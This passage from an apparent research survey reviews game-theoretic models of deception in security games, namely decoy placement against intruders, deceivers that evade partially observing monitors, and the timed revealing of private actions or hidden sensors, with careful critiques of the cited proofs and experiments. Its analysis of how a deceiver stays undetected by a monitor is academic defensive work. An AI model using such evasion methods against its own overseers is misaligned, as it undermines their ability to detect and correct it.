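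The main example has twelve states, of which s0 and s1 are the real targets. Kulkarni and colleagues give each state a *rank*, the smallest number of steps within which the intruder can reach a target whatever the defender does. Targets have rank 0. A *greedy* intruder always moves to a state of lower rank.

At s5, the intruder can play b1, which leads to s7, or b2, which leads to s2. State s2 is one step from the target s0. With no decoys, s5 has rank 2 and s7 has rank 3, so a greedy intruder plays b2 and goes on to s0. A trap at s7 would not change this, because the intruder has no reason to go there.

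Now suppose s7 is a fake target. Its rank in the intruder's view falls from 3 to 0, and the rank of s5 falls from 2 to 1. State s2 also has rank 1, so moving there no longer looks like progress. The greedy intruder plays b1 and moves into the decoy.

A decoy of either kind at s7 protects s8 and s9, because the intruder cannot get from either state to a real target without passing through s7. The defender must still choose a1 at s9, which leads to s8 and then to s7. The other move, a2, would make the intruder no more suspicious, but it leads to s6, from which the defender cannot save the targets.

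Kulkarni and colleagues prove in general that, against greedy intruders, fake targets protect every state that traps in the same places would protect, and sometimes more. A fake target stops whoever enters it, just as a trap does, and it can also attract intruders that would have gone elsewhere. This attraction never hurts the defender, because a state looks closer to a target than before only when a new, shorter route ends at the fake one.

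An intruder that chooses at random is harder to attract. Kulkarni and colleagues assume it may play any move that keeps it in the region where it thinks it can win. Both b1 and b2 do this at s5, so the intruder may go to s2 and reach s0, and s5 is no longer in the defender's winning region. This intruder ignores rank, and a fake target changes only the ranks, so the intruder behaves the same way whether s7 is a trap or a fake target. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that traps and fake targets are always equally good against such an intruder.

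### Whether random choice helps the deceiver

In the eight-state game, the deceiver could win from more states with probability one than it could for sure. In 2024, Kulkarni and colleagues prove what looks like the opposite. For any placement of decoys, a state from which the defender wins with probability one is also a state from which it is sure to win, and the reverse can fail, as it does at s5. (The sentence that introduces this theorem in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round, but the proof and the examples are clear.)

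The two papers use the same names for different assumptions about how the mark chooses:

| | Sure winning | Almost-sure winning | Larger region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020 | the most damaging of all moves that keep the mark's supposed win | a random choice among the same moves | almost-sure |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024 | the most damaging of the moves that reduce the rank | a random choice among all moves that keep the mark's supposed win | sure |

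The 2020 paper keeps the set of moves fixed, and a random choice from that set is easier for the defender to handle than the most damaging one. The 2024 paper also changes the set. A greedy intruder has so few moves that even its most damaging choice is easier to handle than a random choice among many. In a single decoy game, the defender's region would be smallest against the most damaging of all rational moves, at least as large against random ones, and largest against greedy ones.

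The change of assumption is partly justified, because the mark has a different goal in each paper. In the eight-state game, it only has to keep the deceiver away from something, which it can do by going in circles. The intruder in the 2024 paper, by contrast, has to reach a target. If it could make any move that kept it in its winning region, it might wander there forever, so the model needs an assumption that ensures progress, such as greedy or random moves. But Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder can be sure of winning without being greedy at every step, so "sure" there means safe against every intruder that never takes a detour, not against every rational intruder.

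Perhaps every deception needs an assumption of this kind. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) looks for the best deception against any response, and separately for the best one when the deceiver knows how the victim makes decisions. In the first case, the victim may happen to choose the policy that is best in the true game, and then the deception achieves nothing.

Assuming that the intruder will go for the most valuable target can also leave the defender worse off. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) tests ways of distributing deception across networks of eight and sixteen nodes. Putting all of it on the most valuable target did worse than placing it at random. In these games, the defender loses about three times as much when an intruder gets away as it gains by capturing one, so leaving the rest of the network without deception is a poor choice.

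### Choosing where to put the decoys

Kulkarni and colleagues want to place a defender's decoys where they protect the most states. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, so they place the decoys one at a time, each where it adds the most protected states. They place fake targets before traps because fake targets are at least as effective against a greedy intruder.

Decoys can overlap, and they can also help each other. Kulkarni, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives*, an earlier paper that considers only traps, show this in a game with fifteen states named a to o. The defender may place two traps, and the possible places are j, k, l and m. Counting each combination of a state and a checklist stage separately, single traps protect the following:

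| Trap at | Number protected | States |
|---|---|---|
| j | 2 | f, j |
| k | 4 | f, g, and k at two stages |
| l | 2 | h, l |
| m | 3 | e, i, m |

The best possible pair of traps is k and l, which together protect eight, including c and d, which neither trap covers alone. At c, for example, the intruder can move to f, g or h. A trap at k covers f and g, and a trap at l covers h, so with both in place the intruder has no safe move. If the defender chose traps by their individual numbers alone, it would pick k and then m, which together protect only seven. The one-at-a-time method picks k and l because it recalculates the whole protected region after each trap.

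The method does not always find the best placement, and Kulkarni and colleagues give a bound for how far it can fall short. Under certain conditions it protects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the number of states that the best placement would protect. The conditions concern how the value of a decoy depends on the decoys already there:

- The number of protected states is *submodular* if a further decoy never adds more to a larger collection than it would to a smaller one. A sufficient condition is that decoys never help each other, so that a collection protects exactly the states that its members protect separately.
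- It is *supermodular* if a further decoy never adds less to a larger collection. A sufficient condition is that the regions protected by adding either of two decoys to a collection have nothing in common beyond what the collection already protected.

The 2024 paper claims the 63 percent bound in both cases and cites *Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) for the method. Bai and Bilmes do give that figure for submodular functions, where it is a classic result, but their guarantee for supermodular functions can be much weaker. It is the smallest ratio, across all decoys, of what a decoy protects alone to what it adds when all the others are already in place. If a decoy protects two states alone but adds twenty when placed last, the guarantee is at most a tenth of the best result. Bai and Bilmes also prove that, in general, no efficient algorithm can do much better unless P equals NP.

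This gap in the argument doesn't matter when the defender may put a decoy on any state in the region. Suppose every state but one already has a decoy. A decoy on the last state can add at most that one state. If the function is supermodular, that decoy can't add more than one state on its own either, so every decoy protects only itself, and all placements of the same size are equally good. The claimed bound is in serious doubt only if the defender can use some states and not others, as in the game with fifteen states.

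That game meets neither condition. The traps at k and l protect more together than separately, so the function is not submodular. The traps at j and k both protect f, so together they protect five rather than six, and the function is not supermodular either. This overlap also contradicts the 2024 paper's claim that two groups of decoys always protect at least the sum of what each protects alone. The one-at-a-time method still found the best pair here, but the theorem did not guarantee this. Many realistic cases are likely to meet neither condition, since networks often have both several routes to the same place and several ways out of it.

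### The cat and the mouse

Kulkarni and colleagues tried the method on a seven-by-seven grid with four blocked cells. A cat, the defender, guards two pieces of cheese at (row, column) positions (1, 6) and (4, 6). A mouse tries to reach either piece without being caught. The cat has two decoys, which can be mousetraps, fake cheese, or one of each. The game has 4,050 states, each defined by the animals' positions and whose turn it is, with 16,200 moves between them. Placing the two decoys one after the other requires solving 85 games, 43 for the first decoy and 42 for the second. Checking every pair of cells would require solving 903, even if both decoys were the same kind.

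The *value of deception* measures success as the share of the mouse's winning states that become winning for the cat, excluding states where the mouse already has the cheese. Placing the first trap at (1, 5), next to a piece of cheese, gives a value of 0.28. Adding a second trap at (5, 5) raises it to 0.5.

Traps work best close to the real cheese because many routes pass through the same few cells there. If the cat is far enough away for the mouse to run along row 1 to the cheese, a trap at (1, 5) catches it from any starting point between (1, 0) and (1, 4), while one at (1, 1) catches it only from (1, 0). Fake cheese can work even off the mouse's route to the real cheese. It works well in the middle of the grid, where it is closer than the real cheese to a mouse starting in the upper left corner. The paper gives the best cell as (3, 3) in one scenario and (4, 5) in another, which is inconsistent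 because the first step of both is the same calculation. In Kulkarni and colleagues' cell-by-cell comparisons, fake cheese does at least as well as a trap, as the theorem requires.

The value of deception counts every state equally, including some where play may rarely start. A defender who knows where intruders usually get in would do better to check whether those states are in the protected region, which the same calculation also shows.

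### Random graphs

In a second experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues generated random games with 150 states, split evenly between the two players, and one to five moves at each state. They selected four games with interesting results and placed up to five decoys in each, using either traps or fake targets and assuming either a greedy or a randomizing intruder.

The results of two of the games were consistent with the theorems, and in one of these the type of decoy and the type of intruder made no difference. The results of the other two seemed to contradict the theorems. In one, traps did better than fake targets against a greedy intruder. In the other, both kinds of decoy did better against a randomizing intruder than fake targets did against a greedy one.

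Kulkarni and colleagues trace these reversals to the placement method. The theorems compare decoys in the same places, but the method puts traps and fake targets in different ones. In the game where traps did better, the best single fake target was at state 22, with a value of 0.750, against 0.681 at state 101. The method therefore chose state 22 first, and the best second choice was then state 80, for a total of 0.792. The traps went to states 101 and 74. Fake targets in those two places would have reached 0.806, but the method couldn't select that pair after choosing state 22. The loss here is small, one or two states in a game of this size, but a defender can't estimate how often it will be larger from four games chosen for their interest.

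## When the mark sees only part of what happens

In the decoy games, the intruder saw every move but was wrong about what some of the machines were. Fu reverses the roles, making the intruder the deceiver and the defender the mark. The defender knows how the system works and what an honest user wants. But it can't see everything that an agent on its system does, and what it does see may fit an honest user as well as an intruder.

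Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that studies what a monitor can conclude from watching a system run. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) explains that an observer knows something only if it is true in every run that fits the observations so far. The monitor's verdict on a claim about the run can therefore be "true", "false" or "undecided", and once it is "true" or "false", later observations cannot change it. A deceiver only needs the mark to stay undecided about whether it is dealing with an honest user, and does not have to convince the mark that it is.

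### What the mark keeps track of

The system is a Markov decision process with a single agent, either an honest user or a deceiver. Each has its own target states to reach and unsafe states to avoid. The mark knows the user's targets but not the deceiver's. Some states look alike to the mark, so it sees only which group of look-alike states the agent is in. Fu considers two kinds of mark, one that sees every action and one that sees none.

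The mark assumes that an honest user plays to win with probability one. An action is *permissible* in a state if at least one almost-sure winning strategy of the user sometimes takes it there. Equivalently, every state the action could lead to must lie in the user's almost-sure winning region. Fu proves that a user who chooses at random among all the permissible actions, giving each some positive probability, still reaches the target with probability one. The mark therefore has to accept a lot of aimless wandering as honest play, but an action with even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the winning region is not permissible.

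The mark keeps a belief set B, which contains the states an honest user could be in, given everything seen so far. When a mark that sees actions observes action a, it updates the set in three steps:

1. It removes every state in B where a is not permissible.
2. For each state that remains, it lists the states that a could lead to.
3. From this list, it keeps the states that look like what it sees now.

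In symbols, let Post(s, a) be the states that a can lead to from s, let Allowed₀(s) be the user's permissible actions at s, and let O be the group of states that look like the one the agent has just reached. The new belief set is

B′ = ⋃ { Post(s, a) ∩ O : s ∈ B and a ∈ Allowed₀(s) }.

A mark that can't see actions has to consider all of them. Its rule is the same, except that the union also runs over every permissible action a at each state.

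If B′ is empty, no honest user could have produced what the mark has seen, so the deception is exposed. In the model, exposure is permanent.

The belief set contains every position the agent could occupy if it were an honest user. If the agent is a deceiver, its true position may not be in the set.

### The same action, noticed and unnoticed

Fu illustrates the check on a graph with six states. The user wants to reach f0 and the deceiver wants to reach f1. An agent that enters either state stays there.

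| State | Looks like | Permissible actions for a user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | no other state | a leads to 2; b leads to 3 |
| 2 | 3 | a leads to 2 or 3; b leads to 4 or f0 |
| 3 | 2 | a leads to 4 |
| 4 | f1 | a leads to f0 |

When an action can lead to two states, chance decides which. At state 3 an agent can also take b, which leads to f1. An honest user would never take b there, because the user could then never reach f0.

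Suppose the mark sees actions, and a deceiver goes from state 1 to 3 to f1 by taking b twice. After the first b, the belief set is {3}, because b leads only to 3 from state 1. The second b is not permissible at 3, so the belief set becomes empty and the mark knows the user is not honest.

Now suppose the agent takes actions a, a and b, and its true path is 1, 2, 3, f1. The belief set is {2} after the first action and {2, 3} after the second, since the mark can't tell whether the agent has stayed at 2 or moved to 3. When the mark sees b, it removes state 3 and keeps state 2, from which b could have led to 4 or f0. Its new observation matches 4 but not f0, so the belief set becomes {4}. The mark thinks it is watching a user who is one step from finishing, but the deceiver has already reached f1.

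Both runs end with the agent taking b at state 3 and arriving at f1. They differ only in what the mark knew beforehand. Whether a move looks suspicious here depends on what the mark has seen as well as on the state of the game. In the decoy games it depended only on the state, so the planner could delete suspicious moves from the graph in advance.

A mark whose model included intruders would keep both f1 and 4 in its belief set in the second run. It would still be undecided, but it would know that there were two explanations. Fu's mark knows that intruders exist but tracks only where a user could be, so it has no record of how close an intruder might be to its goal.

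### What "unnoticed" means

A history is the sequence of states and actions in a run. Two histories are *observation-equivalent* if the mark sees the same thing in both. In the second run, the true history 1, a, 2, a, 3, b, f1 is observation-equivalent to 1, a, 2, a, 2, b, 4, which an honest user could produce.

Fu extends this idea from histories to strategies. Two strategies are observation-equivalent if every history that one of them can produce looks like some history that the other can produce, and vice versa. A deceiver's strategy is then non-revealing if it meets two conditions:

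- It is observation-equivalent to some almost-sure winning strategy of the user.
- It reaches the deceiver's own target with probability one while avoiding the deceiver's unsafe states.

Fu also proves in a lemma that a strategy that goes unnoticed by a mark that sees actions also goes unnoticed by one that doesn't. The second mark has less information, so it can't detect anything the first would miss.

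The converse is false, since the first run exposed the deceiver when the mark could see the actions but passes the check when it can't. After one step, the mark can't tell whether the agent went from 1 to 2 or to 3, so its belief set is {2, 3}. After the second step it is {4}, since a user could have gone from 1 to 3 to 4.

### What better sensors do

A larger example is a grid of 25 cells, numbered 0 to 24 row by row from the top. Four of them (1, 7, 16 and 17) are obstacles in which an agent gets stuck. The user wants to reach cell 0, at one end of the top row, and must stay out of cell 4, at the other end, until then. Cell 4 is the deceiver's target. Every move may slip to one side. Fu notes that a mark that could see the whole grid should always detect the deceiver, because the two goals conflict.

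The mark knows where the agent starts, but after that it relies on sensors that switch at random between different areas. A *yes/no* sensor reports only whether the agent is in the area it currently covers. A *precise* sensor also reports which cell the agent is in, as long as that cell is covered. Fu tested three layouts:

- Layout A switches between two rows and two columns.
- Layout B switches between one row and one column.
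- Layout C switches between a block of six cells around the user's goal and three cells in the bottom row.

| Layout | Sensor | Actions visible? | Starting cells from which deception can succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes/no | no | 20–24 |
| B | yes/no | no | 5, 10, 15, 20–24 |
| C | yes/no | no | 5, 10, 15, 20–24 |
| C | precise | no | 20–24 |
| C | precise | yes | none |

Fu also reports that once the mark sees actions, the deceiver can't succeed from any starting cell under layouts A and B. Better observation can also slow the deceiver without stopping it. In Fu's sampled runs, the deceiver took longer under layout A than under layout B because the mark could narrow its belief set more often.

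These eight starting cells are the most there could be in the 25-cell grid. Under the movement rules, an honest user can be certain of reaching cell 0 from only the same eight cells, which make up the rest of the left column and the bottom row. From anywhere else, every course of action risks entering a forbidden cell, so an agent that started there would have no permissible action, and the mark's belief set would be empty after one step. With yes/no sensors and hidden actions, layouts B and C therefore give no protection for any starting cell where an honest user could plausibly be.

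The same calculation shows that an "honest user" in this model has only one permissible action in seven of the eight cells, and that action can be strange. Cell 5 is directly below the user's goal, but going up is not permissible because the agent might slip sideways into cell 6, from which it can't be sure of avoiding the obstacles. Instead, the user must push against the wall on the left and wait to slip up or down. Visible actions probably help the mark so much largely because the deceiver has very little honest behavior to imitate. But a real user who walked up from cell 5 to cell 0 would also be classed as an intruder. Fu's results measure missed intruders but not false alarms, which would also matter for a practical monitor.

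In the last set-up, no starting cell allows deception to succeed, because the mark begins by knowing the agent's position. Deception can still succeed from 20 of the 519 combinations of position and belief that the algorithm examined, and in all 20 the mark is unsure where the agent is. A mark that starts without knowing the agent's position might therefore not be safe, which limits how far a defender could rely on the table.

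The other detail is that Fu's construction allows the deceiver only actions that would be permissible in at least one state of the belief set, even when the mark can't see actions. The definition of non-revealing deception doesn't require this, since the mark wouldn't see the difference. The algorithm could therefore miss strategies that would go unnoticed, and the two results with five starting cells may be too low, though by at most three cells each.

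Fu suggests that a defender could use this kind of analysis to choose sensors that rule out deception. Rahmani, Shell and O'Kane (2021) study a similar design problem in *Sensor selection for detecting deviations from a planned itinerary*. An agent declares which routes it may take through a building, and the system has to determine afterwards whether it kept to them. A set of sensors is good enough if no declared route produces the same readings as an undeclared one. In their example, one sensor sits on a window between two rooms and responds to a person in either, so it can't show which room the agent entered.

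Sometimes no selection of sensors is good enough, even one that includes every available sensor. When a good enough selection exists, finding the smallest is NP-hard, although Rahmani and colleagues solve problems of moderate size with integer programming. Their observer's task is harder than that of Fu's mark in one way, because a move that triggers no sensor leaves no record, so the observer can't count the steps between readings. But the observer also has a declared set of routes to check against, which makes its task easier, while Fu's mark knows only where an honest user wants to end up.

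Their requirement is also very demanding because it covers harmless detours as well as dangerous ones. But a mark that doesn't know the deceiver's goal can't easily tell which detours are harmless.

### Possible but wildly improbable

The belief-set check tests whether an honest user *could* have produced what the mark saw, but ignores how likely that is. Suppose the mark watches an agent choose "up" twenty times, and the agent slips to the left every time, with a 5 percent chance of each slip. The chance of twenty slips in a row is about 10⁻²⁶. If "up" was permissible every time, the belief set is still not empty and the agent passes.

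Fu ignores the size of the probabilities because almost-sure winning doesn't depend on it. This is a good reason when working out whether the deceiver reaches its target, but a much weaker one when working out whether the mark notices.

One better defence is that Fu's mark can't calculate how likely a history is, because it doesn't assume that users follow any particular strategy. But that only prevents it from calculating the probability of the user's choices. The probabilities of the slips are part of the system, and the probability of those twenty slips is at most 10⁻²⁶ whatever strategy the user follows.

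Another defence, that long histories are always improbable, fails because an honest user would slip to the left about once in twenty moves, and this one has done so every time. The defence relies on the fact that any particular sequence of 86 coin tosses is about as unlikely as the twenty slips, yet nobody finds it suspicious. With the slips, the mark can see that something is wrong without knowing what the deceiver wants.

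Researchers who study secrecy faced the same problem. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2018) describes a system in which Bob types a word chosen at random from a list of n words, and the system shows it to Alice. With a small probability ε, a cosmic ray strikes and Alice sees a random word instead. Alice can never rule out any word, so Bob's word stays secret under a definition that considers only what is possible. But once she sees a word, the probability that Bob typed it is 1 − ε(n − 1)/n. With a thousand words and a cosmic ray one time in a hundred, that probability rises from 0.1 percent to 99 percent. Halpern and O'Neill conclude that such definitions are too weak in practice.

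Research on anonymity has a similar notion called "possible innocence". According to *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011), a system provides it as long as no suspect is certain to be the culprit, however likely their guilt is.

A mark can suspect deception before the evidence rules out innocence. Engineers distinguish exact fault detectors, which never report a fault that hasn't happened, from approximate ones, which may do so with a small probability. *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* also considers an intermediate case, in which the designer can make that probability as small as desired. Fu later co-wrote *Covert Planning against Imperfect Observers* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which presents a similar model whose observer uses a likelihood-ratio test.

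The objection casts doubt only on Fu's findings of successful deception, because the definition doesn't distinguish a convincing imitation of a user from twenty slips in a row. If the belief-set check already catches every deceiver, as it does with precise sensors and visible actions in the grid, a mark that also considered probabilities would catch them too.

### A match in one direction

Fu's definition requires that everything the deceiver's strategy might show the mark is something the user's strategy might show, and vice versa. But Fu's explanation of the definition in words includes only the first requirement, and the proofs for both kinds of mark establish only that one.

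The difference matters even in the six-state graph. Against a mark that sees actions, the deceiver can succeed only by taking b at state 3 while the mark thinks it may be at 2. An honest user whose strategy matches the deceiver's must therefore sometimes take b at 2, which sometimes leads by chance straight to f0, a state the mark can recognize on sight. The deceiver must never enter f0, because it could not leave and would never reach f1. So no winning strategy of the deceiver matches any honest user's strategy in both directions, and the definition, read literally, excludes the strategy that Fu uses to illustrate it.

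If the mark can't see actions, both directions can hold until the deceiver reaches its target. An honest user that goes from 1 to 3 to 4 looks exactly like a deceiver that goes from 1 to 3 to f1.

In a single run, only the first direction matters, because the mark can only check whether a user could have produced that run. The one-way version is therefore a reasonable reading of "unaware" for an intruder who comes once, and it is the version the theorems support. A mark that watches the same agent many times could also notice that some outcomes never occur. Fu doesn't give the probabilities in this graph, but suppose b at state 2 leads to f0 half the time. An honest user who took b there in ten separate runs would have a 99.9 percent chance of going straight to f0 at least once, while the deceiver would never do so.

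### After the deceiver reaches its target

The deceiver is guaranteed to go unnoticed only until it first reaches its target. In the six-state graph, the deceiver is then at f1 and the mark's belief set is {4}. An honest user at 4 has one permissible action, a, which leads to f0. The deceiver can't leave f1, so at the next step the mark sees the agent where it was before. No honest user could still be there, so the belief set becomes empty and the mark discovers the deception one step after the deceiver has reached its target.

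Whether late discovery matters depends on what the deceiver has gained by then. If it has already copied a file, being discovered may do it little harm. If the mark can still cancel a payment, or if the deceiver wants to come back the next day, hiding the deception for one step doesn't help much.

A small change to the graph would keep the mark undecided forever. Suppose that action a at state 4 fails half the time and leaves the user where it is. A deceiver that sits at f1 and keeps taking a now looks like an unlucky user at 4. The mark expects an honest user to finish eventually, but no finite number of failures proves that the user won't. In Bollig's terms, "the user eventually reaches its target" is not a *safety property*, meaning a property whose violations all become certain after finitely many steps. In the original graph, the mark could establish that a user wouldn't finish only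 because the rules gave a user at 4 no way to stay there.

In the changed graph, the deceiver would pass the belief-set check at every step. After twenty steps, though, the chance that an honest user would still be stuck at 4 is about one in a million.

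## Deception that the mark discovers along the way

Some deceivers can still reach their goal after being discovered, because the mark learns the truth too late to use it. Suppose a robot can jump over walls and its pursuer doesn't know this. The robot reveals the ability the first time it jumps, which does no harm if that jump puts it out of the pursuer's reach, but if it jumps too early, the pursuer will guard the walls from then on.

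Kulkarni and Fu study this kind of *action deception* in the paper that the four-state graph comes from. The deceiver has some *private actions* that the mark doesn't know exist. The players agree about the states and the goal, and both see every move, so using a private action reveals it. The deceiver has to decide when to first use each one.

### How the mark's picture changes

Let X be the set of the deceiver's actions that the mark knows about. An *inference mechanism* is a rule η that gives the mark's new set, η(X, a), after the mark sees the deceiver take action a. The new set must contain a and can contain other actions. Kulkarni and Fu give the example of a mark who thinks that the deceiver can climb one or two stairs at a time. If the deceiver jumps five, the mark can infer that the deceiver could also jump three or four.

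The mark's perceptual game depends only on X, so the planner can represent all the games the mark might come to believe in as an *inference graph*. Each node is a perceptual game. Each arrow is labelled with an action and leads to the game the mark will believe in after seeing that action. If the mark already knows the action, the arrow leads back to the same node.

The planner then combines this graph with the true game. A position in the combined game is a pair (s, γ), where s is the state of play and γ is the mark's current perceptual game. Action a changes both parts at once:

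(s, γ) → (T(s, a), E(γ, a)),

where T gives the next state in the true game and E follows the arrow in the inference graph. The product is an ordinary game on a graph, so the deceiver can plan what the mark will know in the same way as it plans where to move.

For this to work, the deceiver has to know η, and the mark has to assume after each discovery that its new picture is complete, just as it assumed the old one was. A person who had just watched an opponent jump over a wall would probably wonder what else the opponent could do.

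### The right moment in the four-state game

Suppose a1 is private in the four-state game and the mark knows only about a2, which the earlier table left out. Both actions lead from s3 back to s2, but only a1 leads from s1 to the goal. The mark is *ignorant* until it sees a1 and *informed* afterwards.

| State | Mark is | Who moves | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | ignorant | Mark | b1 to s1 or b2 to s3; both look safe |
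| s3 | ignorant | Deceiver | a2 to s2; or a1 to s2, after which the mark is informed |
| s1 | ignorant | Deceiver | a1 to s0, the goal |
| s2 | informed | Mark | b2 to s3; b1 now looks dangerous |
| s3 | informed | Deceiver | a1 or a2 to s2 |

If the deceiver plays a1 at s3, the token goes to s2, just as it would with a2. But the mark now knows about a1 and can work out that the deceiver would use it to win from s1, so the mark will always play b2 and the deceiver can never win. If the deceiver plays a2 at s3, the mark still doesn't know about a1 and may play b1. The deceiver can then play a1 at s1, which reveals the action but immediately wins the game.

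### Why the mark's luck matters

Kulkarni and Fu prove that action deception doesn't help a deceiver who must be *sure* of winning. An extra action can never hurt the player who has it, so as the mark learns about more of the deceiver's actions, the set of states it considers safe can shrink but not grow. A mark that doesn't know all of those actions therefore still considers every truly safe move safe, though it may also mistake dangerous moves for safe ones.

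Now start the backward computation from the positions where the deceiver wins even against an informed mark, and try to add another position. There are two cases:

- If it is the deceiver's turn, an action that led into the winning region would have made this position a winning one already.
- If it is the mark's turn, the mark has at least one move that is truly safe. That move also looks safe, so in the worst case the mark chooses it.

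No position can join, so the winning region stays the same.

The argument holds only because the mark is wrong about actions. In the eight-state decoy game, the mark was instead wrong about the deceiver's goal, so the only move that would have saved the mark looked dangerous. As a result, the deceiver gained a state even under sure winning.

The second result, proved with the four-state game, is that action deception can help a deceiver that only needs to win with probability one. As in the eight-state game, the mark is assumed to choose at random among the moves that look safe, so an ignorant mark at s2 behaves like the coin in the earlier version. If the deceiver keeps playing a2 at s3, it wins from s2 and s3 with probability one, whereas it would have lost from those states to an informed mark.

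The whole gain depends on this assumption. By the first theorem, a mark that starts in a truly safe state in any game of this kind can protect itself without learning anything, if it happens to choose the right safe-looking move each time.

Kulkarni and Fu also give an algorithm for finding the positions from which a deceiver wins with probability one. It removes the positions from which the deceiver has no chance of winning, then keeps every remaining position from which the deceiver can avoid the removed ones forever. The algorithm gets the four-state game right, but it can count too many positions in other games because a deceiver can avoid the removed positions forever without ever winning.

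For example, suppose s3 is a dead end and a new state, s4, lets the deceiver either wait or move to s2 without revealing anything. The deceiver can't win from s4 with probability one, because waiting achieves nothing and the mark may play b2 at s2. The algorithm still accepts s4, since the deceiver has some chance of winning from there and can also wait forever. Fu's two-set algorithm, described earlier, would reject s4, because it rebuilds the set of winning positions from the goal after each removal. The printed algorithm never leaves out a winning position. So the gains in the experiments may be too high, if the software followed that algorithm, but they aren't too low.

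### Capture the flag

Kulkarni and Fu test the method on a five-by-five grid with walls and fences. The deceiver has to capture two flags in the mark's territory. The mark tries to stop it but can't leave that territory. The mark thinks that both players can only walk north, east, south or west, but the deceiver can also jump over walls and cut fences.

The inference graph has four nodes because the mark may know about neither of the deceiver's abilities, only jumping, only cutting, or both. Seeing the deceiver jump in one direction teaches the mark that it can jump in all four directions. Cutting a fence reveals the ability to cut and also leaves a gap that the mark can walk through.

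An earlier version of the paper, also by Kulkarni and Fu, uses a four-by-four grid where a robot must visit two flags. The robot can move diagonally in three directions, which its adversary doesn't know at first.

| Game | States | Winning without deception | Winning with deception | Share of the other states gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, both flags | 2,048 | 934 | 1,172 | 21% |
| 5 × 5, flags in any order | 6,388 | 6,133 | 6,370 | 93% |
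| 5 × 5, flags in a fixed order, no collisions | 4,880 | 4,724 | 4,868 | 92% |

The table counts the states from which the deceiver wins with probability one. Under sure winning, the two larger games show no gain, as the first theorem requires.

The gains of 93 and 92 percent are shares of the states from which the deceiver would lose without deception. In both of the larger games, the deceiver wins from about 96 percent of states without deception, so deception adds wins from less than 4 percent of all states. On the smaller grid, deception adds wins from nearly 12 percent of all states, although it recovers a much smaller share of the states that would otherwise be lost.

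### When the mark needs time to react

In capture the flag, the mark changes its strategy as soon as it sees a new action. A mark may also discover the deception before it can respond. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) studies a deceiver that relies on sensors to find out where it is. The mark sees everything and can jam one sensor at a time, but it doesn't know about one of the sensors. It learns of this sensor when the deceiver first uses it, and can jam it only after a delay.

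In the smallest example, the deceiver moves by chance from s1 to either s2 or s3. Action b leads to the goal from s2 but to a dead end from s3, and action a does the opposite. The deceiver can't tell the two states apart without the hidden sensor, which covers only s3. A mark that knew about the sensor would jam it, but if the mark needs one step to react, it can't do so before the deceiver gets the single reading it needs to choose the right action.

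Udupa and colleagues ran two larger experiments, one on a network of 25 nodes with one hidden sensor and one on a six-by-six grid with two. They counted the starting positions from which the deceiver reaches its goal with probability one:

| Mark's delay | Network | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden sensors | 9 | 6 |
| 0 steps | 9 | 6 |
| 1 step | 12 | 8 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 12 |
| 3 steps | 15 | 14 |

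With no delay, hiding a sensor gains the deceiver nothing in either experiment. The mark sees which sensors the deceiver is using before it decides which one to jam, so it can jam the hidden sensor before the first reading. The private action in the four-state game avoids this problem because the game ends before the mark can respond.

A longer delay before the mark reacts helps when the deceiver needs more than one reading. From cell 21 of the grid, the deceiver may need to use a hidden sensor twice in a row. It can be certain of winning if the mark takes two steps to react, but not if the mark takes only one, because the mark then jams the second reading.

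The mark could also become suspicious before the deceiver uses the hidden sensor. Udupa and colleagues define the *revealing time* as the first moment at which the deceiver does something that makes no sense in the mark's perceptual game. Some moves do this without involving the sensor, but they prove that these never help a deceiver that wants to win with probability one. The only ones that matter are those that give up the deceiver's last chance of winning in the perceptual game. They lead to positions where the mark could win even against an opponent that saw everything, so better sensors can't help the deceiver. The deceiver should therefore behave as the mark expects until it uses the sensor.

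### Choosing when to stop playing along

A deceiver that can't win with probability one may still want to maximize its chance of winning. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study this problem in games where both players move at the same time and each has its own targets. Their example is soccer on a three-by-five grid, where the deceiver can secretly move two cells down in one turn. When the players enter the same cell, each has a 50 percent chance of getting the ball.

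The mark sees where the players are but not which actions the deceiver takes. The deceiver begins with the strategy σ that the mark expects, which is its equilibrium strategy in the mark's perceptual game. At some point it switches, once and for all, to π, its equilibrium strategy in the true game. The mark's behavior after the switch goes through three phases:

- Until it detects the change, it keeps playing its own equilibrium strategy in the false game.
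- Once it knows that something is wrong but not what, the deceiver can't predict what it will do.
- If it learns the true game, it plays the equilibrium strategy for that game.

Shi and colleagues define the value of a switching plan p by assuming the worst about the second phase:

value of deception = min over β of u(p, β) − u(π, π′).

Here β ranges over all the mark's possible behaviors that fit the three phases, π′ is the mark's equilibrium strategy in the true game, and u is the deceiver's payoff, a discounted probability of winning. The formula compares the deceiver's guaranteed payoff from the plan with its payoff if the mark had known everything from the start.

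The mark detects the switch with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running score of the evidence. After each turn, the score S becomes

max{0, S + log(P₁/P₀)},

where P₀ is the probability of the observed change in position if the deceiver is still playing σ, and P₁ is its probability if the deceiver has switched to π. The mark raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. In the main experiment this is 2, so recent play must be about seven times as likely under π as under σ. Shi and colleagues concede that a real mark couldn't calculate P₁, because π may use an action it has never heard of. They give the mark this knowledge to make the deceiver's task harder.

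The planner tracks the position, the score and whether the deceiver has switched. If the alarm goes off, the calculation stops, and the deceiver's payoff is set to the equilibrium value of the true game from that position. This estimate is cautious because one player's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees the deceiver at least that value however the mark plays. In their theorem, Shi and colleagues claim only that the plan they compute is no better than the best switching plan, which is true by definition. Their proof also shows, more usefully, that the planner's estimate is a lower bound on what the deceiver will actually get.

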